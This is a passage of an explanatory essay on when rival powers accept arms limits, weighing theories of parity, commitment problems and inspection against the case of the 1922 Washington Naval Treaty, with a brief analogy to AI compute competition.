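# Do rival powers accept arms limits when they are ahead, behind or level?

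## What counts as being ahead, behind or level?

An arms limit is an agreed restriction on the number, type, quality or use of a military capability. Rival powers have signed such agreements for more than a century. The United States, Britain and Japan cut their battleship fleets to fixed ratios in 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers and missile defences in 1972. One common explanation for why rivals agree to limits is the military balance between them, meaning whether each government is ahead, behind or level. The same question now arises over artificial intelligence (AI), in which the United States and China compete.

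Governments have accepted arms limits when ahead, behind and level, though their incentives differ in each position. A government that is behind has good reason to want limits but little to offer in exchange, while one that is ahead can more easily make concessions but may see no need to because of its lead. *Under the gun*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), argued that Russia will not take arms control seriously while it holds a military advantage on its western flank, so Europe should rearm. Parity, meaning rough equality between rivals on a stated measure, seems the natural time for a deal, since neither side has a lead to surrender and each can offer the other the same restraint. Bonin (2015), in a doctoral dissertation on nuclear-armed rivals, wrote that political science lacks a strong theoretical basis for understanding why they accept mutual limits at all.

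### Level on which measure?

An arms limit has to be mutual, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race*, which excludes disarmament that outsiders impose by force, as the United Nations did in Iraq in the 1990s. Parity is harder to define. In the master's thesis *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899–1987*, Morriss (1990) defined it as approximate equivalence between military forces, whatever their composition, and listed several forms: regional or strategic, conventional or nuclear, in quantity or in quality. Two countries can be level on one of these and unequal on another.

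Nuclear weapons also complicate the comparison, because a government may care less about matching its rival's arsenal than about being able to retaliate. Strategic parity means that each nuclear power can inflict unacceptable damage on the other even after absorbing a first strike. A University of Illinois glossary, *nuclear policy terms*, calls this "mutual assured destruction" and stresses that the weapons must be protected, since only those that survive the first strike can be used to retaliate. An article in Russia in Global Affairs (2023) reports a similar expert view, that deterrence is stable when both sides have about the same ability to strike back.

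These measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Two countries, North and South, each have 1,000 missile launchers, half on land and half on submarines. North's missiles carry one warhead each and South's carry three. Assume that a surprise attack would destroy every land-based missile and no submarines, and that 400 warheads are enough to do unacceptable damage to either country.

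| Measure | North | South | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1,000 | 1,000 | Level |
| Warheads | 1,000 | 3,000 | South leads three to one |
| Warheads left after a surprise attack | 500 | 1,500 | South leads three to one |
| Can still do unacceptable damage (400 warheads) | Yes | Yes | Level |

A negotiator for North who called the two forces equal and an opponent of the treaty who called them grossly unequal could both be telling the truth. Strategic parity can also end without any change in the launcher count. It would end if South built a defence able to stop 200 warheads, because only 300 of North's surviving warheads would then arrive.

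The threshold of 400 is a political judgement. *Strategic Stability Revisited*, in Russia in Global Affairs, gives the criterion associated with Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, as 400 to 500 one-megaton warheads, enough to kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 70% of Soviet industrial capacity. American studies in the 1950s had estimated that a country would lose 40% of its population and 60% of its industry to only 50 weapons. If the threshold were 50, North could lose nine-tenths of its submarine missiles and still have strategic parity with South.

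In AI, a comparable measure is compute, the processing power (mostly from specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI systems. A compute gap is the difference in usable compute between two countries or projects. Like a launcher count, it is only one measure of who is ahead.

### Today's balance, tomorrow's balance and what leaders believe

The current balance is how the rivals compare today, and the expected balance is how a government thinks they will compare later if the arms race continues. A country that has twice as many missiles as its rival but builds them half as fast is ahead on the current balance and may well be behind on the expected one.

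A government's expectations about its future position can matter more than the current count of weapons. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), Robert Jervis criticised arms control theorists for comparing only the payoffs of striking first and striking second. He argued that a government also considers how well it will do if peace lasts. If it is satisfied and optimistic, it may hold back even in a dangerous crisis, but if it expects its position to deteriorate badly, it can rationally attack for a slight military advantage. Jervis was explaining war, and his argument is a reason not to assume that fear of the future leads to negotiation. It can do so, however. William Lippert's *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025), which includes work with Jordan Becker, notes that weaker states may accept an unfavourable balance in peacetime if they expect a worse one.

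Leaders act on the balance they perceive, which may be wrong. Lippert holds that perceptions, particularly those of the stronger party, matter as much as the forces themselves. According to *To Arms Control or Not* (2010), a comparison of two historical arms races, governments that know their intelligence is poor tend to overestimate the rival, while governments that wrongly trust their intelligence may grow complacent. A country can therefore be ahead and negotiate as though it were behind. Public statements are a poor guide to these beliefs because, as Lippert observes, governments may understate their own strength and overstate their adversary's. Internal estimates from before the agreement are better evidence than speeches. They are also better than archives opened decades later, because a corrected missile count doesn't change what leaders believed at the time.

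### Asking, talking, signing and staying

Accounts of arms control often don't distinguish between a government asking for talks, agreeing to talk, signing limits and complying with them.

A proposal for arms limits is weak evidence of whether its sponsor wants them, because proposing them is easy. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, favours bold opening proposals partly because a rival that rejects them has to explain itself in public. CSBA's *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* adds that most successful treaties began as American proposals that the other side rejected outright. A refusal therefore does not settle whether the other side will eventually accept limits.

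States hold what CSBA calls "negotiations about negotiating", on the scope and structure of the process, before formal talks begin. According to a summary by NCJRS, a US government reference service, of a work on Arab-Israeli diplomacy, each party must believe before it commits itself that the present situation no longer serves its interests, that a fair settlement is available, and that the balance of forces will permit one. The list does not include trust, and War on the Rocks, an online journal of security affairs, points out that states often negotiate without it. A state may also negotiate with no intention of reaching an agreement, so Morriss sorts Soviet conduct into abstaining from talks, negotiating without meaning to conclude an agreement, negotiating seriously, and concluding one. *Arms Control and Arms Race* describes talks that become a charade, in which each side wants only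 to avoid blame for the failure.

A claim about who was ahead when rivals negotiated should specify a date, because the balance can change during the talks. Before signing, the rivals must take the time to find a bargaining range, a set of terms that both prefer to continuing the race, and ratification may then require a second bargain at home. The negotiations for the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty lasted almost a decade, long enough for the balance to shift a good deal between the opening session and the signing.

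Governments also sometimes leave or cheat on agreements they have signed. Breakout means leaving or cheating fast enough to gain an advantage before the rival can respond. Fear of breakout can prevent a deal through a commitment problem, in which one side will later be able, and tempted, to break the terms. Inspectors can detect cheating, but no treaty makes punishment automatic. The Global Governance Institute, in *Stabilizing Europe's Security Architecture After the Russo-Ukraine War*, counts about 30 agreements on conventional forces between European adversaries since the First World War and judges roughly half of them at least somewhat successful.

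### What the limits are for

The puzzle of the unwilling leader assumes that governments negotiate to improve their relative position. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer distinguishes three purposes, each based on a different theory of why wars happen.

People who blame war on military-industrial interests and the attitudes they spread want fewer weapons overall and weaker institutions for producing them. They see this disarmament as a long-term goal and will support modest treaties as steps toward it. The military balance matters little for this goal, and a leader who shares it may give up more than the rival does.

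People who blame certain kinds of weapons want stability, so they try to restrict forces that reward a first strike and protect forces that can survive one. A leader pursuing stability has a reason to let a rival keep, or even acquire, a secure means of retaliation, because a rival that fears losing its missiles may fire them early. People who want stability tend to favor permanent rules because they think the weapon itself is the danger.

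The third purpose, advantage, rests on the belief that particular states cause wars and that peace depends on keeping them weaker. A government with this aim can use arms limits competitively, to hold a rival back where it is strong, steer the race towards fields that favour the government's own industry, or postpone the race to a better moment. It may discard the limits once circumstances change. The leader wants limits that preserve its lead, while the side behind wants limits on whatever the leader does best.

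Maurer gives several ways in which two governments that both seek advantage might still sign the same agreement. One side may trick the other. A politically weak leader may accept poor terms to gain credit at home. Each side may gain in a different field, or both may expect to benefit because they disagree about how the agreement will work out over time. Departments of the same government can also support a treaty for different reasons, one as a permanent safeguard and another as a temporary delay.

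Equal terms therefore do not show that the rivals were level or wanted to cooperate. *Arms Control Among Rivals* (Maurer 2021) advises the United States to seek equal limits for competitive reasons, in areas where it can compete effectively but cannot predominate, and to let adversaries lead in weapons it does not want.

### Four claims about the balance

The simplest claim is that states limit arms at parity. Morriss argues that the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously and conclude meaningful agreements only if it had clear parity with a threatening state, and that if it were behind, it would talk while building up its forces. A case in which a government accepted a meaningful limit while clearly behind on the measure its leaders watched would count against the claim. Long periods of parity without a treaty would not, because parity could be necessary without being sufficient. There are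 so many measures that an analyst can nearly always defend the claim by finding one on which two signatories were level, so the choice of measure has to be based on what the leaders themselves were counting.

A competing claim is that the leader accepts limits to lock in its lead. War on the Rocks reports that early in the Cold War American leaders sought to entrap the Soviet Union in agreements that would support US nuclear superiority. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary of his research, *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, Tobias Risse argues that major powers can shape negotiations so that the heavier restrictions fall on their rivals. He finds, however, that rivalry with another major power does not substantially affect their support for arms control. A leader that turned down terms preserving its lead, or signed terms allowing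 its rival to catch up, would be evidence against the claim.

Lippert examined 29 European agreements on conventional forces since 1918 and found that the existing balance changed in only seven. The other 22 support lock-in less than their number suggests, because they were not all cases of a leader protecting a lead. Some froze a rough equality or a battle line, and some were peace terms that victors dictated to the defeated. In the seven exceptions, the stronger party accepted a relative loss, which is hard to reconcile with lock-in unless it gained something elsewhere.

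Instead, the side that is behind may accept limits to stop the gap from growing. CSBA uses this reasoning when it suggests that a rival that comes to expect a growing disadvantage may start to see negotiated parity as worth exploring. The claim would be weakened if a state that was behind refused a freeze while the gap was widening, or if it negotiated for years and signed only after catching up, which is the pattern Morriss expects. A request for talks from the weaker side proves very little, since a government that was stalling would also ask for them.

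The remaining claim is that whichever side fears the future accepts limits, whatever the current balance. It overlaps with both lock-in and the fear of a growing gap, because a leader may worry about losing its lead and a laggard about falling further behind. A leader that signs while its lead is growing fits lock-in but not this claim. A laggard that signs while it is catching up fits neither this claim nor the wish to stop a growing gap. The claim fails if governments that expected to gain from the race accepted binding limits, or if governments that expected to lose ground rejected limits that would have protected them. Testing it requires forecasts written before the deal, because a historian looking back can find worried officials in almost any government.

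All four claims may give the balance too much weight. *To Arms Control or Not* compared the Soviet-American nuclear competition, which produced decades of negotiation, with a nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France, which produced none. It found that much of the difference was explained by whether the arms race was tied to the rest of the rivals' diplomatic relationship, and little by how they compared their forces or how good their intelligence was. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and the essay is presented as a preliminary probe. Jervis reached a compatible view, attributing the success of arms control at the end of the Cold War more to change inside the Soviet Union than to shifts in the balance of power. Even Morriss, who treats parity as the necessary condition, found that the most persistent Soviet reason for negotiating seriously was the need to move scarce resources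 into the civilian economy, a pressure that a government can feel whether ahead, behind or level.

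## Why would a leader, a laggard or an equal accept limits?

A government that wants to spend less on weapons, as Morriss found the Soviet leadership did, could in principle agree with its rival on whatever division of power an arms race would have produced, and both would save money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find it puzzling that such agreements are rare, for the same reason that war is puzzling. They take the comparison from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which argues that because fighting is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to it. A theory of arms races has to explain why rivals fail to agree on limits, just as Fearon argued that a theory of war has to explain why governments fail to reach that settlement.

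### Terms that both sides prefer to a race

In this invented example, states A and B compete for influence worth 100, and an arms race would cost each of them 10. If both expect the race to end in an even division, racing is worth 50 minus 10, or 40, to each. Each will therefore accept any share of at least 40, which leaves at most 60 for the other. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 40 to 60, with an equal split in the middle. Only the two governments' expectations vary in the table.

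| What they expect from a race | A's minimum | B's minimum | Shares for A that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expects to win 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Both expect A to win 80 | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 |
| A expects to win 80, B expects to win 50 | 70 | 40 | None |
| Level today, but both expect A to win 80 later | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 |

When both sides expect A to win 80, the range of deals they would both accept is as wide as before, because its width is the combined cost of racing. But A would now rather race than accept 50, so a negotiator who insists on an equal split will get no agreement, even though both sides would accept many unequal ones.

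Disagreement can remove the range of deals both sides would accept. If A expects 80 and B expects 50, their minimum demands are 70 and 40, which add up to more than the 100 available. A smaller disagreement may only narrow the range. If A expected 60 and B expected 50, they would demand at least 50 and 40, and any share for A between 50 and 60 would satisfy both.

In the last row, the two powers are level now but are not expected to stay level. A demands 70 because it compares an agreement with the arms race it expects. If B shares A's forecast, they can agree on terms that would look unfair based on today's weapons alone. If B expects the powers to stay level, it demands 40 and there is no deal.

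Rival powers therefore don't need parity to reach a deal. Parity makes equal terms acceptable if both governments expect it to last. It may also reduce disagreement about who would win a war, provided both governments measure their forces the same way.

The cost of racing matters as much as the forecast. If both states expect an even division but the race would cost B 30 instead of 10, B would settle for 20 and A could hold out for as much as 80. A state with a strained economy may therefore accept poor terms even when its forces are level, and one that can race cheaply may refuse generous terms even when it is behind.

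Fearon argued that strictly rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so two governments that keep disagreeing, even when this prevents a deal, must have different information. They could share it, but each has an incentive to exaggerate to get better terms, and the other knows this. Proving a claim can also weaken a government's position, because revealing a secret weapon helps its rival counter it.

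Governments can also be too pessimistic. According to Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958), in 1914 the Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. In the example, shared pessimism makes a deal easier. If A and B each expected to win only 40, each would settle for 30, and the range would run from 30 to 70. But France and Germany still went to war that year. Estimates of army size are not forecasts of who would win a race, but the case suggests that two worried governments won't necessarily reach agreement.

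### The promise that a rising state cannot make

An agreement can lie inside the bargaining range and still fail because one side will later want to break it. Fearon argued that this commitment problem, and not growth alone as in the familiar account, explains why a declining power would launch a preventive war against a growing rival. The rising state has good reason to avoid a war while it is weak, so it should offer concessions now and promise more later. But nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong.

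The illustration can be extended over several years, with influence worth 100 in each. A and B are level this year, but from next year A could win 80. B can act at once, by a crash arms programme or an attack, and keep half for good, which is worth 40 a year after costs. If B waits, A will concede only the 10 a year that B could get by racing from behind, so B loses 30 in every later year. A can compensate B only from this year's 100, because B cannot rely on A's promises about later years.

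If A's advantage will last one year, B needs 70 now. If it will last two years, B needs all 100. If it will last three years or more, no offer is large enough. B then does better by acting at once, even though both states would gain from an agreement they could trust.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced several kinds of conflict to this mechanism, including preventive wars, attacks by a state that gains from striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In each, large and rapid shifts in power can lead to war. Speed matters in the example because a slow shift would let A compensate B a little each year. Powell also described another mechanism, in which a state compares the cost of deterring an attack with the expected cost of eliminating the threat. Limits that made deterrence cheaper would weaken that reason for war.

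The commitment problem depends on who is losing ground, so it can affect a leader, a laggard or an equal. A power that is losing ground can act early without attacking, as Britain did before the First World War. Admiral Tirpitz, who built up the German navy, expected it to pass through a "danger zone" in which Britain might destroy it. Huntington writes that British leaders talked about such an attack but that the government never seriously considered it. Instead, Britain built more ships and strengthened its ties with France and Russia.

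A limit on weapons can solve the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power that causes it. The state that expects to grow then needs compensation. In the one-year example, a freeze at today's equal forces would give A 50, but A expects 70 from racing. B could add concessions on trade or territory worth between 20 and 40 and still do better than in a race. The bargain as a whole would then favor A, even though the military terms were equal. B would also have to trust A to keep to the freeze, which requires some way of detecting cheating.

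### Seeing enough without exposing too much

A state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect its weapons, but according to Coe and Vaynman, inspectors who can find forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the permitted ones. Any deal therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

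The model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, the watching state either offers a settlement or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to arm in secret. Without a deal, the first state refuses monitoring and arms, and the watching state may respond with force or an arms race.

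A deal deters secret arming if the expected punishment is at least as large as the temptation:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects it. S is the benefit the deal creates, which a cheating state would lose. G is the advantage of having the new weapons over being caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight the states give to the next period. Success also triggers punishment, because in the model everyone can see the finished weapons.

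To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose λ is 0.2, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 30, with δ close enough to 1 to ignore. The temptation is 0.2 × 100 − 2, or 18. The punishment reaches 18 when τ is 0.5, so the watching state must be able to detect at least half of all attempts. If the new weapons were worth 140 instead of 100, it would have to detect about 83%.

Spying may be enough to reach that level, and the rivals can then agree without inspections. Otherwise they need cooperative monitoring, and the security requirement limits how open the inspected state can safely be. No deal is possible when the inspections needed to catch half of all cheating would also make an attack worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections carried no such danger, the two states could always make a deal, even with imperfect monitoring and however strong the temptation to cheat.

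The severity of the conflict depends on what is being limited and what is near it. A ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons would involve inspecting a few large, slow-working plants, while a ban on turning that material into weapons might require visits to many military bases. Inspections are also riskier for a secretive state whose army runs the relevant sites than for an open one whose private companies run them.

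Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq, the years between the world wars and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

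Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. Civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be turned to military use, so verifying limits on armies and air forces would have needed intrusive inspection. Britain opposed such inspection partly because it would have exposed British military shortages. In 1932 the Admiralty said some stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level" that was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared that if France saw the shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

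During the Cold War, satellites could monitor fixed missile silos without inspections. Missiles on mobile launchers were harder to see. The talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles show how negotiators can reduce the conflict between transparency and security. The United States first proposed anytime, anywhere inspections, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed inspecting only one production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than endanger it.

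The model implies that a weaker state may want limits but refuse inspection. If its safety depends on hiding how few weapons it has or where they are, openness could harm it more than an arms race would. It may refuse inspectors even while complying fully, as Iraq did. Strong states have such secrets too. American officials resisted inspections between the wars partly because Japan might have learned about the defences of the Philippines. Inspection is dangerous for any state with a weakness that inspectors would expose, and laggards are more likely to have one.

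These cases are good evidence that fear of exposure obstructs agreements, but weaker evidence that it is the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. Their model also assumes that the two sides agree on everything except whether one of them is secretly arming. In the earlier example, A expected 80 and B expected 50, so even perfect inspection would not have given them a deal. Coe and Vaynman address the related point that some leaders believe in superiority. They reply that even those leaders should want it at the lowest possible cost, but this argument works only if the rival accepts that it would lose the race.

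### What a race can settle

Rivals may also be unsure which of them can afford to keep arming. Andrew Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000) models arms races as the result of a dispute combined with uncertainty about whether at least one side can bear higher military spending. Arlt's *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (2018) sets out the steps. A challenger demands a larger share of whatever is in dispute, and only the challenger knows whether it is rich or poor. If its rival believes it is rich, the rival gives way, so a poor challenger can sometimes succeed by bluffing. If the rival is sceptical, it refuses and both arm. The challenger's spending then reveals its wealth, and the two bargain again. A rich challenger gets a larger share, while a poor one has to accept the old division.

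If both sides know each other's resources from the start, they settle before racing and buy only enough weapons to deter each other. Kydd therefore concluded that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed, in a dispute whose outcome is uncertain. He also concluded that arms races do not necessarily make war more likely, and may make it less likely, because they reduce that uncertainty. A laggard with large resources would have good reason to reject an early freeze, because the terms would reflect its current weakness.

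The peaceful ending depends partly on the assumptions that the states dislike gambling, can divide the disputed good in any proportion, and arm only once. In Kydd's 1997 model, states are unsure of each other's motives instead of each other's wealth. They may learn from a race how much a rival can spend, but not why it is spending. As Arlt explains, two states that are content with the existing order but fear each other can read each other's weapons as proof of aggression and go to war.

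Rivals may still build up arms before they stop, even if they know everything about each other. Fearon's draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) models two identical states that decide in each period whether to build one unit of weapons and whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many weapons as the defender. If the states value conquest enough relative to the cost of building, both build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other added none. Each then has the smallest whole number of weapons greater than 1/(m − 1).

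If a state needs three times its rival's weapons to win (m = 3), the two states stop at one unit each, because a second unit would give either only a two-to-one advantage. If m is 1.5, they stop at three units each, because a fourth would fall short of the 4.5 needed to win. If any numerical advantage were enough, they would build forever. In a version of the model where extra weapons only improve the odds of victory, the states may fight at the outset because they expect the build-up to cost too much.

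Small arsenals are vulnerable to breakout because one additional weapon makes a large proportional difference. Coe and Vaynman similarly conclude that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban. The states in Fearon's model stop building at equal numbers of weapons because he made the states identical, so the result does not show that parity produces restraint. When he let one state build faster, it ended up with more weapons, and the race carried some risk of war.

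### Races in quantity and races in quality

Kydd and Fearon treat weapons as a quantity that grows. Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which states expand their existing kinds of force, from qualitative races, in which they replace those forces with more effective kinds. He thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war, partly because innovation in qualitative races tends to bring rivals back towards equality.

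Huntington observed that the weaker state usually starts an arms race and nearly always aims at parity or superiority. A leader seldom finds it worthwhile to extend a two-to-one lead to three to one. This suggests that a leader could accept a freeze in numbers more easily than a laggard, unless the laggard expects a new weapon to make those numbers irrelevant.

The mid-nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France shows how that can happen. Britain had far more sailing warships, so France concentrated on steam and then on ironclads, warships protected by iron armour. By 1858 each navy had 29 steam-powered ships of the line, although Britain still led by 35 to 10 in sailing ships of the line. France equalled or exceeded Britain in ironclads from 1860 to 1865. British industry then caught up, and by 1866 Britain led by 19 to 13, close to the old ratio of three to two.

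Innovation had favoured France, the laggard, only temporarily. During that time, a limit on sailing ships would have done France little harm, while a ban on ironclads would have protected Britain's lead. The British navy's traditional policy was to avoid introducing anything that would make its own ships obsolete, but to respond quickly if a rival did. A leader in numbers thus has a reason to limit new types of weapon, while a laggard with a promising design has a reason to leave them unrestricted.

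Huntington's view of qualitative races is disputed. Arlt notes that Brito and Intriligator modelled a missile war in 1984 and found that improving weapons was more dangerous than adding more, because a state needs more weapons to deter a technologically advanced rival. Their result depends on how many weapons survive an attack, whereas Huntington generalised from the history of rivalries. A new weapon could therefore bring two states level in numbers and still leave one less able to retaliate.

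### Early limits or late ones

The commitment problem is a reason to agree limits before an expected shift in power, because a state that has already pulled ahead will have little incentive to honour equal terms. In Kydd's model, that may be too early, because the rivals do not yet know who can sustain the race, and a sceptical government will want to see its opponent spend before it concedes anything. Both arguments can apply to the same pair of rivals. Waiting then gives them a better idea of who can sustain the race, but it also makes an equal agreement harder to keep.

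Huntington and Fearon also disagree about whether waiting is dangerous. Huntington thought the risk of war was highest at the start of a race, when one state challenges the existing balance and the other has to respond. If the rivals survive this phase, regular increases become predictable and an accommodation becomes more likely. In Fearon's 2011 model, races between unequal states may become more dangerous as they continue, though this result is tentative. Identical states in the model become secure from breakout only after they have built enough arms, so a very low limit agreed too early would be unstable without good monitoring.

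The Federation of American Scientists, which reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, calculated averages from his list of thirteen races. The five that ended in war lasted about 5 years, the three that arms control influenced lasted about 10, and those that faded away lasted about 20. These figures fit Huntington's claim but are weak evidence for it. War cuts a race short whatever caused the fighting, so races that end in war tend to be brief. The five races that ended in war also led to only two wars, and four of those races began in 1934.

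In Coe and Vaynman's model, limits become possible when monitoring is good enough and safe enough, perhaps because of a new satellite or a better inspection procedure. The model gives no special importance to how long an arms race has lasted or to the balance of forces, so two rivals might sign at parity because monitoring had improved, not because their forces were equal.

Laggards often build for years and sign only when they have caught up. They may have been waiting for parity, as Morriss would expect, proving that they could afford the race, building a force large enough to withstand breakout, or waiting for a way to monitor their rival without admitting inspectors. The treaty's date does not show which of these motives they had. Internal records might, if they show whether leaders worried about equal numbers, the budget, how many weapons would survive if the rival cheated, or what inspectors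 would see.

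## Who was ahead when the naval powers agreed limits in 1922?

Internal records of this kind survive from the talks that produced the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed on 6 February 1922. The treaty limited their capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), the largest and most heavily armed warships of the time. The First World War had weakened the French and Italian navies, so the main bargain was between the United States, Britain and Japan. Britain had the largest fleet afloat, but the United States was building enough new ships to overtake it.

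### Ships afloat and ships on the way

In August 1916 Congress approved the American programme of ten battleships and six battle cruisers, which were faster than battleships but had thinner armour. President Woodrow Wilson continued it after the war. His successor, Warren Harding, and Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921. By then American yards had finished one of the sixteen ships. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) reported that some of the other fifteen were more than 80% complete and that the government had already spent over $330 million on them.

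The table estimates the size of the three fleets by adding up tonnages from Hughes's opening offer and the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). "Newer ships" are those afloat that the treaty let each navy keep.

| Capital ships, in tons | Britain | United States | Japan | Ratio, with the United States at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
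| All ships afloat | 990,000 | 730,000 | 480,000 | 136 : 100 : 66 |
| Newer ships afloat | 580,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 116 : 100 : 60 |
| Newer ships plus those begun or ordered | 750,000 | 1,120,000 | 560,000 | 67 : 100 : 50 |

The first British figure is slightly high, because Britain had already scrapped some of the old ships it includes. Britain was still well ahead on ships afloat, but most of its lead consisted of old vessels. Completing the 1916 programme would have more than doubled the tonnage of newer American ships and put the United States about 370,000 tons ahead of Britain.

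Japan also planned eight more ships that it had not yet begun. If they had matched the average size of the seven it was already building or collecting materials for, its newer fleet would have reached about 890,000 tons, and Britain would have been third unless it ordered more ships. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) describes third place in a continuing race as the worst outcome Britain faced.

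### Why each government preferred to stop

British leaders did not want to give up first place. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, said he would pawn his shirt before he let America dominate the seas. But when he and his colleagues discussed the American programme in December 1920, they concluded that Britain might be "outdistanced" unless it accepted overwhelming expense. John Maurer quotes these discussions in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Lloyd George said Britain would be competing with a country that had the greatest resources in the world and a growing population. He also feared that the United States might retaliate by demanding harsh repayment terms for Britain's war debt. These forecasts date from a year before the conference, so historians did not have to infer Britain's fear from the result.

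The United States could afford to win a naval building race, but Congress might not pay for it. Senator William Borah had tried to stop battleship building by cutting naval appropriations, and in 1921 Congress voted overwhelmingly for his resolution calling for a conference to reduce naval spending. President Harding, who had wanted to complete the building programme, gave in and issued the invitations.

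Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, found that Harding still felt strongly about building the six battle cruisers. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, Harding wanted an offer drastic enough to convince the country he was sincere and to win support in Congress if other powers refused it. Lodge expected them to refuse. Harding said privately that if they did, the United States would enter an arms race. His chances of getting the ships thus depended partly on other governments rejecting the offer, and when they accepted it, he lost his best argument for the programme.

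Japan's navy wanted eight battleships and eight battle cruisers as powerful as the new American ones. The navy's budget had risen more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921, to almost a third of national spending. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, had won approval for the ships but now admitted that Japan could not keep up the pace. The United States could have spent much more. An American naval writer, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), put American naval spending at less than a tenth of federal revenue. Katō concluded that Japan's defence depended on avoiding war with America through diplomacy.

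### What Hughes offered to scrap

The US Navy's General Board, which advised on the size of the fleet, had recommended limits that allowed much more building. According to an account from Kansas State University, it proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. Hughes kept the board's ratio of 10:10:6, usually written as 5:5:3, but halved the tonnage. He proposed that all three countries stop building immediately, abandon all their unfinished capital ships, scrap many old ones, and begin no new ones for ten years.

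| Hughes's offer, November 1921 | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships abandoned | 15 (618,000 tons) | 4 (172,000 tons) | 7 (289,100 tons) |
| Older ships scrapped | 15 (227,740 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) |
| Total tonnage given up | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |
| Ships kept | 18 | 22 | 10 |

Japan would also cancel the eight ships it had not yet begun. The United States would give up the most tonnage overall and more than half of all the new tonnage. Britain would give up about half of the old tonnage. In effect, the United States was offering to give up a future lead if Britain gave up its present one.

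The old ships had much less military value than their tonnage suggests. The writer in Teaching American History claimed that some American naval authorities had wanted for years to dispose of 15 of the 17 old battleships the United States was to scrap under the treaty, because they were useless and the navy would be more efficient without them. He argued that the treaty stopped the battle fleets from growing but hardly reduced their present fighting power.

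Harding and Hughes presented the offer as fair because it was based on existing strength. But they counted work already done on unfinished ships as part of that strength. Without that rule, equality between Britain and the United States would have been much harder to justify. Any ratio, including one applied to compute, depends on agreeing what to count.

### Ten to seven or ten to six

Japan accepted the offer in principle but asked for 70% of American tonnage instead of 60%. Its naval staff calculated that it needed 70% to win a war in the western Pacific, where it would be fighting close to home. As 1914-1918-online explains, American planners had reached a similar estimate, which is why they insisted on 60%. Under the American ceiling of 525,000 tons that the three countries later agreed on, the difference was only 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty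 allowed, but both navies believed it could decide a war.

Each side also had a count that supported its position. The Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. Hughes counted ships under construction and wrote in a cable, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, that the ratio with Japan was "nearer 10–5 than 10–6". He called 10:6 a liberal offer and said that a higher ratio would mean a return to competitive building. Both counts roughly match the first table, where Japan had about two-thirds of American tonnage if every ship afloat is counted, and half if only the newer and unfinished ships are.

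Hughes had another advantage, because American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. Herbert Yardley ran their bureau, the Black Chamber, which the State Department and the army funded jointly. According to the U.S. Army, his staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months and learned the lowest ratio that Tokyo would accept. Hughes therefore did not have to guess whether Japan's demand for 70% was a real condition or an opening position.

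The telegrams may have mattered less than their fame suggests. An NSA history credits them with helping the United States out-negotiate Japan. The U.S. Naval Institute account gives them a smaller role, because they confirmed what Tokyo press reports had already indicated about the terms Japan needed. The codebreakers could tell Hughes that Japan would accept 10:6, but Katō still had to persuade people at home.

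### Batteries, bases and the *Mutsu*

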